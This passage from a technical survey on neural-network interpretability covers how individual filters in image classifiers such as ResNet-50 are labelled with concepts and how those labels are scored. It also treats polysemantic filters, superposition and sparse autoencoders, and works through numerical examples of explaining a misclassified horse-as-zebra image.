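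Only 5 of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (closely related to IoU) and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding false entries never lowered recall. Deleting true ones lowered the type of AUC that INVERT and CoSy use for only 53 per cent of the filters, and the mean activation difference for 60 per cent.

The main reason is that most concepts are rare. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images show a concept and that a filter responds equally to those 50 and to nothing else. If 25 of them lose their entry, the filter still responds more strongly to each remaining positive image than to 49,950 of the 49,975 negatives, and equally to the other 25. The AUC drops only from 1 to 0.99975, while the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

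Generated images make this worse, because a prompt produces only pictures that match the label, so researchers cannot see what else activates the filter. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests with generated images can use only scores that favour overly specific labels, and that researchers should not rely on these tests alone.

A further experiment used outputs and other units whose correct labels were known, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. IoU, the measure behind Network Dissection, is therefore fairly reliable, and the human check on the strongest images was the weaker evidence. Passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement, and a label can have the best IoU in a vocabulary and still be poor.

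### A crowdsourced test over all images

Measuring a label's correlation properly requires knowing whether each probing image shows the concept. Paying three raters per image to check the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set costs about $600 per label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost to 72 cents.

Most of the saving comes from choosing the images well. A random sample of 90 photographs will usually contain no example of a rare concept, so it provides almost no information about the correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues instead were more likely to select images that they expected to affect the correlation most, based on the filter's activation and SigLIP's prediction about the concept. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. In their trials, this method needed about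 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

The raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1 per cent of images show a concept and one rater says yes, the probability that the concept is present is only about 6 per cent. If two raters independently say yes, it is about 31 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated such probabilities with Bayes' rule instead of taking a majority vote. When they used SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability, they needed about a fifth as many ratings.

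They tested five methods on 100 units each in ResNet-50 and in a vision transformer, for a total of 1,000 labels at a cost of $720. They estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much, without the two improvements. Annotating every image for every label would have cost far more than that.

Two of the five methods use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect has one summarise captions of image crops, and MAIA is an agent that can generate and edit pictures while it investigates a filter. To keep the comparison fair, every label from Linear Explanations had just one concept. The average correlations were:

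| Method | ResNet-50, same starting probability for all images | ResNet-50, starting probability from SigLIP | Average over both networks and both calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in both networks under both calculations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods that tries to fit all activations. The others concentrate on the images that activate a filter most strongly and tend to produce labels that are too specific. The researchers also suspect that the language-model methods are inconsistent, producing excellent labels for some filters and poor ones for others.

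The ranking calls for a little caution. Oikarinen and Weng, who helped run the study, also created the methods that came first and second. Most methods' labels were tested on the same photographs used to produce them, although *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends keeping the two sets apart. On ResNet-50, the lead over Describe-and-Dissect in the first column is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the averages.

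For explaining errors, the order of the scores matters less than the fact that they are all low. In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in a filter's activation. Rater mistakes lower this figure, and better labels may exist, but the best single-concept label in this study still does not describe most of a typical filter's behaviour.

### Methods from 2026

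Three recent methods add a search, a comparison or a test to the labelling. All three were evaluated on convolutional networks, among other models.

In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model improves a label by trial and error. The program starts with a list of ten ImageNet class names and their scores, made up of the five classes that activate the filter most and five random ones. From this list, the language model proposes a new concept, and a text-to-image model generates five pictures of it. The concept is added to the list with the filter's average activation on these pictures as its score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the top three concepts, which the program scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

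For one filter, the list began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. Across all the networks, the best label was a concept the language model proposed for 25 per cent of the filters on average. For the rest, it was already in the starting vocabulary.

LINE searches for whatever activates the filter most in generated pictures, and CoSy rewards almost the same thing, so it is no surprise that LINE does well on CoSy. On ResNet-50, it scored an AUC of 0.97, against 0.88 for INVERT and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognised this problem and also measured correlations on real photographs, with SigLIP judging how well each photograph fitted the label. LINE's correlation was 0.08, Describe-and-Dissect's 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.03. (These figures are not comparable with the earlier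 correlations, because the calculation differs.)

A label can thus separate generated pictures from ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still be only very weakly related to how the filter responds to the photographs. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained to recognise scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include Linear Explanations in this comparison.

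They also used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. One ResNet-50 filter almost stopped responding when a volcano was removed, and another when a steam train was removed. This is better evidence about a particular photograph than a score on generated pictures. But the editing sometimes left the object in place or added flaws, so a failed test could mean either a wrong label or a bad edit.

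*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses labelling errors caused by objects that often appear together. A filter that detects cartons may get the label "cat" because many of the images that activate it most strongly show cats sitting in cartons. For each strongly activating image, the method finds a contrasting image, the most similar one (according to a model such as CLIP) among those that activate the filter less than average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa.

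The method then removes what the two images share. Write $\phi^+$ for the list of numbers that represents the strong image and $\phi^-$ for the contrasting one, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted list is

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-$$

where $\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle$ is their similarity and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. In a simplified case with two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat", the strong image might be (0.6, 0.8) and the contrasting image (0, 1). Without the adjustment, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The similarity is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the adjusted list is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" wins. The program adds up the adjusted lists of all the strong images, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the word closest to the total.

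$\gamma$ is adjustable because real concepts overlap, and removing everything shared can take away part of the right one. Bouanani and colleagues also give both sets of images to a vision-language model and ask what appears only in the first, which yields more specific candidate labels. They tested the method on filters in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and on features from CLIP models, and report more faithful labels than those from earlier methods. A case study on skin cancer gave similar results. In principle, the method could also correct the label "zebra" for a stripe filter. If the contrasting images were horses, the subtraction would remove the shared animal shape and leave the stripes.

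Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test a label before they accept it. They first select filters with a clear preference, which are those whose 99th-percentile activation across images is high enough relative to the median. For each filter, they crop the 20 images with the strongest activation to the area that the filter responds to. They then group similar crops, so that a polysemantic filter, one that responds to several unrelated concepts, can have several labels. They use CLIP to propose two concepts for each group and a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each concept, and they keep the concept only if its pictures reliably produce a strong response. For one filter in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26.

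In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the new method's labels had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. But the method discards labels with low activation rates, which partly accounts for the high average. On the classifier's outputs, where the right answers are known, the two methods performed almost equally. With a vocabulary of common words, the new method scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787 for similarity between the label and the true class name. With Broden's vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead. The verification step can catch a label unrelated to the filter, but, like CoSy, it would accept "zebra" for a stripe filter.

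### Errors and moderate responses

Someone explaining an error wants to know what a filter's response to the misclassified photograph means, and there is no reason to expect that photograph to be among those that activate the filter most strongly. A moderate response can still decide the outcome if the filter's weights for the two classes differ enough.

A filter's label is less reliable for images that activate the filter less strongly. Oikarinen and Weng looked at random samples from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of images for some of the filters that CLIP-Dissect had labelled most successfully. The labels mostly fitted the top 0.1 per cent. In the wider samples, many images were only loosely related to the label, though labels for colours and other simple patterns fitted better. In a set of 50,000 photographs, the top 0.1 per cent is 50 images. If the misclassified horse ranks two-thousandth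 for a filter labelled "striped", the label describes images that activated the filter much more strongly than the horse did.

In another experiment, Oikarinen and Weng found the filter in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class for each image, then guessed the image's class from that filter's label alone. The guesses were right for 10.3 per cent of the images with labels from CLIP-Dissect, 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection and 2.3 per cent with MILAN. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the labels carry information about the class, but the label of the most important filter was usually not enough to identify it. A wrong guess does not prove a label wrong, since a filter for wheels can rightly contribute to "bus".

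A misclassified photograph may also be unlike anything in the probing dataset. A set of ordinary photographs may contain many zebras and striped shirts but no animals in the shadow of a fence. Generated images do not fill this gap, because a prompt such as "striped" mostly produces typical examples. A label can therefore score well even though nobody has tested how the filter responds to slatted shadow.

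Some methods do try to cover weaker responses. Linear Explanations fits its weighted sum to all the images. Clustered Compositional Explanations, an extension of Mu and Andreas's formulas, divides each filter's activations into five ranges and produces a separate formula for each, so a reader could look up the formula for the range that the misclassified photograph's activation falls into. In the automated comparison that Oikarinen and colleagues ran before their crowdsourced study, these formulas had an average correlation of only 0.15 on ResNet-50, even with 15 concepts per filter. They attribute the weak results of such methods to Broden's vocabulary, which lacks the animal species and other specific concepts that late filters in an ImageNet classifier detect.

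For a single error, a simpler check is to pick out probing images that activate the filter about as much as the misclassified photograph does and count how many show stripes. If most do, and stripes are much rarer in the dataset as a whole, the label is informative at that level of activation. Adding photographs of horses, fences and barred shadows to the probing images would make the check more relevant.

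## Whether one filter stands for one concept

All the labelling methods described so far attach words to single filters, which makes sense only if a filter means something on its own. Concepts might instead correspond to patterns of activation across many filters, in which case the label of any one filter would describe parts of several concepts.

### Filters and random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that single filters have no special status. They treated the activations in a layer as coordinates, so in a layer with 256 filters, the activations at one position in the image define a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per filter. Every other direction is a weighted mixture of filters. Researchers can rank images by how strongly they activate a mixture, just as they do for a single filter.

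Szegedy and his co-authors compared the images that most strongly activated single filters with those that most strongly activated random mixtures of filters, in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits. The images for a random mixture had as much in common as those for a single filter. In the digit network, one filter responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random mixture responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual filters.

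Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was rows of pictures that they judged by eye. The few images at the extreme end of any direction may well resemble each other, and they acknowledge that such pictures do not explain how the network behaves on other images.

Bau and colleagues counted concepts instead of relying on visual judgement. They took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes, and applied a random rotation to produce 256 new directions, each a mixture of all the filters. They then labelled the mixtures with Network Dissection, as they had the filters. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80 per cent. If random mixtures were as meaningful as filters, the rotation would have changed which concepts they found but not how many. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced it more.

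A rotation loses no information. Suppose one filter has activation $s$ for stripes and another has activation $w$ for wheels. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the mixtures $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w-s)/\sqrt{2}$. The first responds to both patterns, so neither word fits it well, but the reverse rotation recovers $s$ and $w$ exactly. If $f$ is the part of the network up to this layer, $g$ is the rest and $Q$ is the rotation, then

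$$g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

for every image $x$. The rotated network therefore makes the same predictions, including the same errors, with far fewer directions that anyone can name.

The experiment by Bau and his co-authors refutes the claim that random mixtures of filters are as easy to name as single filters. Single filters are probably easier to name because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so training does not treat all directions alike. But the experiment does not show that each filter stands for one concept. The researchers counted a concept if some filter overlapped with it well enough, even if that filter also responded to other things. They also compared filters only with random mixtures, and a mixture chosen to match a particular concept might match it better than any single filter does.

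Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, checked whether the network's accuracy also depends more on filters than on random directions. They switched off filters and random directions one at a time in AlexNet and ResNet-18, and recorded the largest loss of accuracy for any class. The losses were larger for filters, but the difference was small when averaged over all classes, because each filter mattered mainly to a few classes.

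### Learned combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single filters with mixtures chosen for the purpose. They ran the Broden images through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and for each concept they learned one weight per filter. To outline a concept, they first reduced each feature map to ones and zeros, using the same 0.5 per cent threshold as Network Dissection. The prediction at each position is

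$$m(x,y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_k(x,y) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The position counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half, which happens when the weights of the filters active there add up to more than zero.

In a second task, they predicted only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, using each filter's average activation. They chose the best single filter on training images, then tested it and the learned combination on images used for neither. The combination did at least as well as the filter for most concepts:

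| Layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting it in the image |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% of concepts | 87.8% of concepts |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best filter. Most of the concepts on which it did worse than the best filter had very few training images or involved very small objects. In conv5, for example, it did worse at detecting 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 training images.

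A combination of filters can imitate any single filter by giving the others a weight of zero, so the number of filters it needs is more informative than whether it does better. In conv5, scene detection was close to its best with about 15 filters, and detection of most other kinds of concept levelled off by 50. Outlining concepts took about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These combinations show that the layer contains information about the concepts, but the network may not use all of it.

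Fong and Vedaldi also found that a single filter was often best for many concepts. Some of this was unavoidable, because the outlining task had nearly eleven concepts for every filter in the first layer. A filter can also be shared because it detects one broader concept. For example, a conv5 filter that was best for sheep, horses and cows seemed to detect the torsos of farm animals.

These results still give the single-filter view some support. For 82 per cent of the concepts in conv5, filters that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. But for many images of a dog or a train, even the best filter had no overlap with the object, often because its response never reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi point out that these failures don't appear in pictures of a filter's strongest responses.

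### Whether networks need selective filters

If clear, specialised filters were essential to a network, that would be a good reason to base explanations on them. Some researchers have tested this using class selectivity, which measures how much a filter prefers one class to the others:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

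*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a filter's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost when the filter was removed. Zhou and colleagues found the same for accuracy over all classes, but they also found that removing more selective filters tended to cause larger losses in accuracy on the class most affected.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn selective filters, which switching off filters in a trained network cannot show. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the filters' average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

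Penalising selectivity in ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. For a single filter, that drop would mean responding about 1.6 times as strongly to its top class as to the rest, down from twice as strongly. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25 per cent at a strong setting.

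The penalty might have shifted the networks' selectivity from single filters to mixtures of filters instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. Labels for filters in these late layers are the most useful for explaining a prediction.

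The experiment also measured selectivity for classes rather than concepts. A filter that detects only grass has low class selectivity if many classes of animal stand on grass. The results show that a network can be trained to classify well without filters that are easy to match to a class, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective filters it has. Meta AI (2020), in a plain-language account of the work, adds that lower selectivity made networks more resistant to blur and noise but more vulnerable to deliberately manipulated images.

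More ordinary training choices can also affect how many filters have a clear label. When Zhou, Sun and their co-authors used dropout, switching off a random half of the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each training step, far fewer filters in that layer were interpretable as measured by Network Dissection.

### Polysemantic filters and superposition

Mu and Andreas found that 31 per cent of the filters they examined by hand were polysemantic. That share depends partly on the vocabulary used in the formulas, because their detector of vertical rails looks polysemantic to anyone who sees only its formula. They also found that the network was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated filters with better-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31), but this does not show that those filters caused the higher accuracy.

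The usual explanation for polysemantic filters is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has filters by giving them overlapping combinations. Suppose a layer has two filters, A and B, and represents three concepts:

| Concept | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| stripes | 1 | 0 |
| wheels | 0 | 1 |
| keyboard | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Filter A is polysemantic, since it responds to both stripes and keyboards. Later layers can still distinguish stripes, wheels and keyboards by using both filters, but concepts that occur together can cause confusion. For example, a striped bicycle activates both filters equally, as a keyboard does. If stripes and wheels rarely appear in the same place, the network can represent a third concept with few errors.

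Superposition remains a hypothesis about why trained networks have polysemantic filters. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it widely accepted and traces it to work including a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small artificial network became polysemantic when its inputs contained only a few active concepts at a time. But the paper also cites evidence that noise or certain training penalties can make filters polysemantic by accident, even when the network has enough room to represent each concept separately.

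A network can have both clear and mixed filters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may give its most important or frequent concepts their own filters and combine the rest. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested a related prediction on transformers, where the nearest equivalent of a filter is usually called a neuron. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are pairs of neurons in separately trained models that respond alike to the same inputs. In vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons.

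Dravid and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4, a language model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most strongly activated each of several hundred neurons. They asked it whether each set showed a single coherent feature. As the models being studied grew, the share of neurons judged coherent rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. If convolutional networks follow the same trend, larger ones will have more filters that a simple label fits, but those filters will make up a smaller part of the network. They did not test convolutional networks, and the top 20 images can make a neuron look more coherent than it is.

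### Alternatives to labelling whole filters

Polysemantic filters can be split by meaning. *PURE* (2024) separates a filter's meanings by their circuits, the connected features in earlier layers that produce the filter's response. An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues looked for directions in the layer's activations instead. For a picture of a keyboard on a striped tablecloth, the layer's activations reflect everything in the picture, while the circuit shows which part drove the filter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to split filters, by inserting an extra layer whose channels each respond to one concept.

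Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, dropped single filters as the basis of the explanation. They rotate a layer's activations and divide the new directions into groups, called subspaces. The contribution of group $j$ to the class score is

$$R_j = \big(U_j^{\top} a\big)^{\top}\big(U_j^{\top} c\big)$$

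where $a$ lists the activations, $c$ describes how the output responds to each of them, and $U_j$ selects the directions in the group. If every group is a single filter and $c$ is the gradient, this is the familiar product of activation and gradient. Rotation leaves the total unchanged, so the groups still account for the whole score. The program searches for groups that each contribute very strongly to some images of the class, while keeping the groups' overall contributions balanced.

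For "basketball", four subspaces in the classifier VGG16 separated the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. Of the 50 classes tested, "zebra" separated best, into evidence from the animal's shape, texture and surroundings. For the horse in slatted shadow, this division could show whether the "zebra" score came from the bands of shadow or from the horse's body.

Chormai and his co-authors removed the image patches that each group marked as most important and measured how quickly the class score fell, with a lower result being better. With one way of calculating contributions, the results were 2.81 for their subspaces, 3.36 for groups of filters with the same Network Dissection label, and 4.07 for random subspaces. With another, tested on only ten images per class, the results were 2.52, 3.30 and 2.96, so grouping filters by label was worse than grouping directions at random.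 Groups do better on this test if they highlight different parts of the image, but different concepts can overlap, as a zebra's stripes and outline do. Someone also has to look at the pictures before the subspaces can be named.

Sparse autoencoders are another alternative, and researchers now use them widely on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the standard form:

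$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad x' = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction across the layer's filters, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction $x'$ close to the original activations. The second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in $z$, so the autoencoder has to represent each image with few directions. If the layer is in superposition, these directions should correspond to the separate concepts.

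*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied an autoencoder to InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). One filter responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two directions that each responded to one orientation and a leftover direction that responded to both. With a higher penalty $\lambda$, the leftover direction responded less and the other two responded more, which suggests that the leftover was a flaw in the autoencoder. The concepts a filter appears to contain therefore depend on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

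A 2025 study of the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports examples of superposition across layers and lists automatic interpretation of the features as future work. Finding cleaner directions still leaves the problem of labelling them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the usual method, looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly, can fail when the feature is not confined to one part of the image.

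### When the label names the wrong concept

Suppose filter A from the example has the label "striped", because stripes are more common than keyboards in the probing dataset. A photograph shows a plain toy horse on a desk beside a computer keyboard, and the network outputs "zebra". The keyboard activates A and B at 0.7 each. Let A's weight for "zebra" exceed its weight for "horse" by 2, and let B's be lower by 1, perhaps because horses often appear with carts. If the other filters favour "horse" by 0.5, the score gap is

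$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.2$$

and "zebra" wins. Without A's response the gap would be −1.2, so the filter really did change the prediction. It also really does detect stripes in many other photographs. But "the network saw stripes" is a false explanation, because the keyboard set the filter off. Someone who believed it might add horses in striped shadow to the training data, which would do little about keyboards.

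The feature map would show the mistake here, since the response would be over the keyboard and not the horse. Filter B is another clue, because stripes alone would not activate it. If the photograph contained both stripes and a keyboard, painting out one at a time would be a better test. An explanation should list every known meaning of a filter until such a check has ruled some out.

Concepts spread over many filters cause the opposite mistake. Suppose 40 filters each respond a little to the bands of shadow on a horse, and each adds 0.05 to the lead of "zebra", for a total of 2. If one filter labelled "grass" adds 0.4, it will come first in a list of the most important filters, and stripes may not appear at all.

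## Explaining a single misclassified image

Even accurate labels do not explain an error by themselves. A reader also needs the activations and weights that produced the class scores. The horse in slatted shadow is simple enough to work through in full. Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only three filters, that all three labels are accurate, and that the network outputs "zebra":

| Filter | Activation | Weight for zebra | Weight for horse | Contribution to zebra | Contribution to horse | Term in the score gap |
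|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 3.6 | −0.4 | +4.0 |
| horse body | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| grass | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | | 5.5 | 2.5 | +3.0 |

The term for "striped" is larger than the gap, so "zebra" would have lost without it. The "horse body" filter reduced the gap by 1.2, and "grass" made almost no difference.

The same numbers show how much weaker the response to stripes would have to be. If the "striped" filter has activation $a$ and the other activations stay the same, the gap is

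$$1.0\,a - 1.2 + 0.2 = a - 1.0$$

The output therefore changes to "horse" once $a$ falls below 1.0. Halving the activation from 4 to 2 is not enough, because "zebra" still scores 1.0 higher. (Conceptual counterfactual explanations automate the search for corrective changes of this kind.) In a real photograph, the other activations would probably change too. A lighter shadow might make the horse's outline clearer and strengthen "horse body", and the output would then change to "horse" at a higher value of $a$.

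The contributions to "zebra" alone would give a misleading explanation. "Horse body" comes second in that column, so a list of the main reasons for the "zebra" score would include it, even though the filter favours "horse". Some recent methods select filters this way, including *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which builds its text from the filters that contribute most to the predicted class. This can explain why the predicted class scores high, but not why it scores higher than the true class.

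Looking only at the true class has the same drawback. *CE-FAM* (2025) examines a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that ResNet-50 classified as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" made a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". Goldfinches are yellow, so the concept probably also raised the goldfinch score, but calculating how much it added to the gap between the two scores requires its contributions to both classes. *FaCT* (2025) reports contributions to both classes for a basketball that its network classified as a volleyball.

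Stripes can also raise the probability of a class that is not in the picture. When a network gave some probability to "tiger" for a photograph of a zebra, *MACE* (2020) traced part of that probability to the striped region. For the invented horse, "tiger" might therefore be another class competing with "horse".

### Strong responses and missing ones

In the example, the most active filter is also the one responsible for the error, but this isn't always the case. Suppose the horse fills more of the picture and "horse body" has an activation of 5 instead of 3. "Zebra" now scores 6.5 and "horse" 4.3, so the network still makes the mistake. "Horse body" is now the most active filter, but it reduces the lead of "zebra". Its term in the gap is −2.0, and switching it off would increase the lead from 2.2 to 4.2.

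A filter that does not respond can also cause an error. Suppose the layer has a fourth filter, "mane", with a weight of 0.9 for "horse" and 0 for "zebra". In this photograph the horse's neck is outside the frame, so the filter's activation is 0 and the scores are the same as in the first table. In a typical photograph of a horse, its activation is 4. Comparing the misclassified photograph with a typical one gives:

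| Filter | Weight for zebra minus weight for horse | Typical activation | Activation here | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | +1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | +3.5 |
| horse body | −0.4 | 3.5 | 3 | +0.2 |
| grass | +0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| mane | −0.9 | 4 | 0 | +3.6 |

The typical photograph has a gap of −4.3, so "horse" wins easily. The misclassified one has a gap of +3.0, a change of 7.3, and the missing mane accounts for slightly more of this change than the stripes do. Either correction alone would be enough, since the gap would be −0.6 with the usual response to the mane and −0.5 with the usual response to stripes. The stripes and the missing mane therefore both explain the error, but a list of active filters includes only the stripes.

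*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) describes a comparison of this kind. The method summarises how a network usually recognises a class in a few prototypes, each a typical pattern of how much different concepts matter, then compares a new image with the nearest one. For one image that the network classified as a flamingo, water counted for more than usual and redness for less. The comparison can also use prototypes of other classes, which would suit a misclassified image. But the result depends on what counts as typical. If most of the horses in the comparison stood in stables, the missing filter might be "wooden door" rather than "mane".

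### Dividing the score among earlier filters

Contributions from earlier layers are only estimates. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, obtain them by starting from the class score and working backwards through the network. At each step, their method divides a filter's relevance among the filter's inputs, in proportion to what each input added to the filter's sum:

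$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h\,w_{hj}}\;R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the sum for filter $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that filter $j$ received from the layer above. An input's total relevance is the sum of its shares from all the filters it feeds into.

For the horse, the method starts with the "zebra" score of 5.5. The step back to the last convolutional layer gives the contributions in the first table, including 3.6 for "striped". Suppose for simplicity that the "striped" filter responded at only one position and that three earlier filters added 3, 2 and −1 to its sum of 4. They then receive proportional shares of 2.7, 1.8 and −0.9, which add up to 3.6 because each step preserves the total relevance.

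The rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49 times the filter's relevance. Researchers therefore use modified rules, and the results depend somewhat on which rules they choose.

The procedure so far is layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that usually produces a single heatmap. Concept relevance propagation also conditions on a chosen filter. To find where the "striped" filter mattered, the program sets the relevance of every other filter in the layer to zero before continuing down to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that filter alone, whose values add up to the filter's relevance, so one calculation shows both where the filter mattered and how much.

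Achtibat and colleagues also illustrate each filter with the images in which it was most relevant to a class, rather than those that activate it most. For several filters in a VGG-16 network, the most strongly activating images suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, but the most relevant images suggested that the network used them mainly for written characters.

They found a real case in which similar activations had opposite effects. Four filters in a late layer all responded to buttons or keys, and their feature maps for a given photograph looked partly alike. For photographs of remote controls, the two filters for round buttons counted towards the class "remote control", the filter for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth filter had almost no effect. For photographs of laptops, these effects were nearly reversed. A method that labelled all four filters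 "buttons" and listed them by activation would miss this difference, which partly determined the classification.

A filter can also be relevant without being decisive. In a photograph of a safe, several of the filters responded to a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and concluded that the watermark had helped the network but was not necessary for the correct answer. One of the filters was legitimately useful in other photographs, where it responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs. The label "watermark" would therefore have explained the filter's response to the safe photograph but not to the puma one.

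### Explaining errors about birds in sentences

Guo and Farrell, in *Semantic Network Interpretation*, turned filter contributions into sentences. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) describe the same method, with somewhat different formulas, in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*. Both versions use CUB-200-2011, a set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Many of the species are similar, so a heatmap over the bird's head may look the same for two rival classes. Each photograph has five captions, from which a program extracted 9,649 adjective-noun attributes, such as "orange beak".

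Each filter gets a probability for every attribute instead of a single label. An attribute scores highly if the photographs whose captions mention it activate the filter strongly:

$$p(t \mid f_k) \;\propto\; p(t)\sum_{x \text{ with } t} a_k(x)$$

The sum covers all photographs $x$ whose captions contain attribute $t$, and $a_k(x)$ is the average activation of filter $k$. The factor $p(t)$ gives more weight to informative attributes. It is larger for attributes that occur repeatedly in the captions of one photograph but in few photographs overall, so "orange beak" gets more weight than "small bird".

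To explain a prediction, the program mixes these distributions according to each filter's contribution to the class:

$$p(t \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \sum_k p(t \mid f_k)\,\big[w(c,k)\,a_k(x)\big]$$

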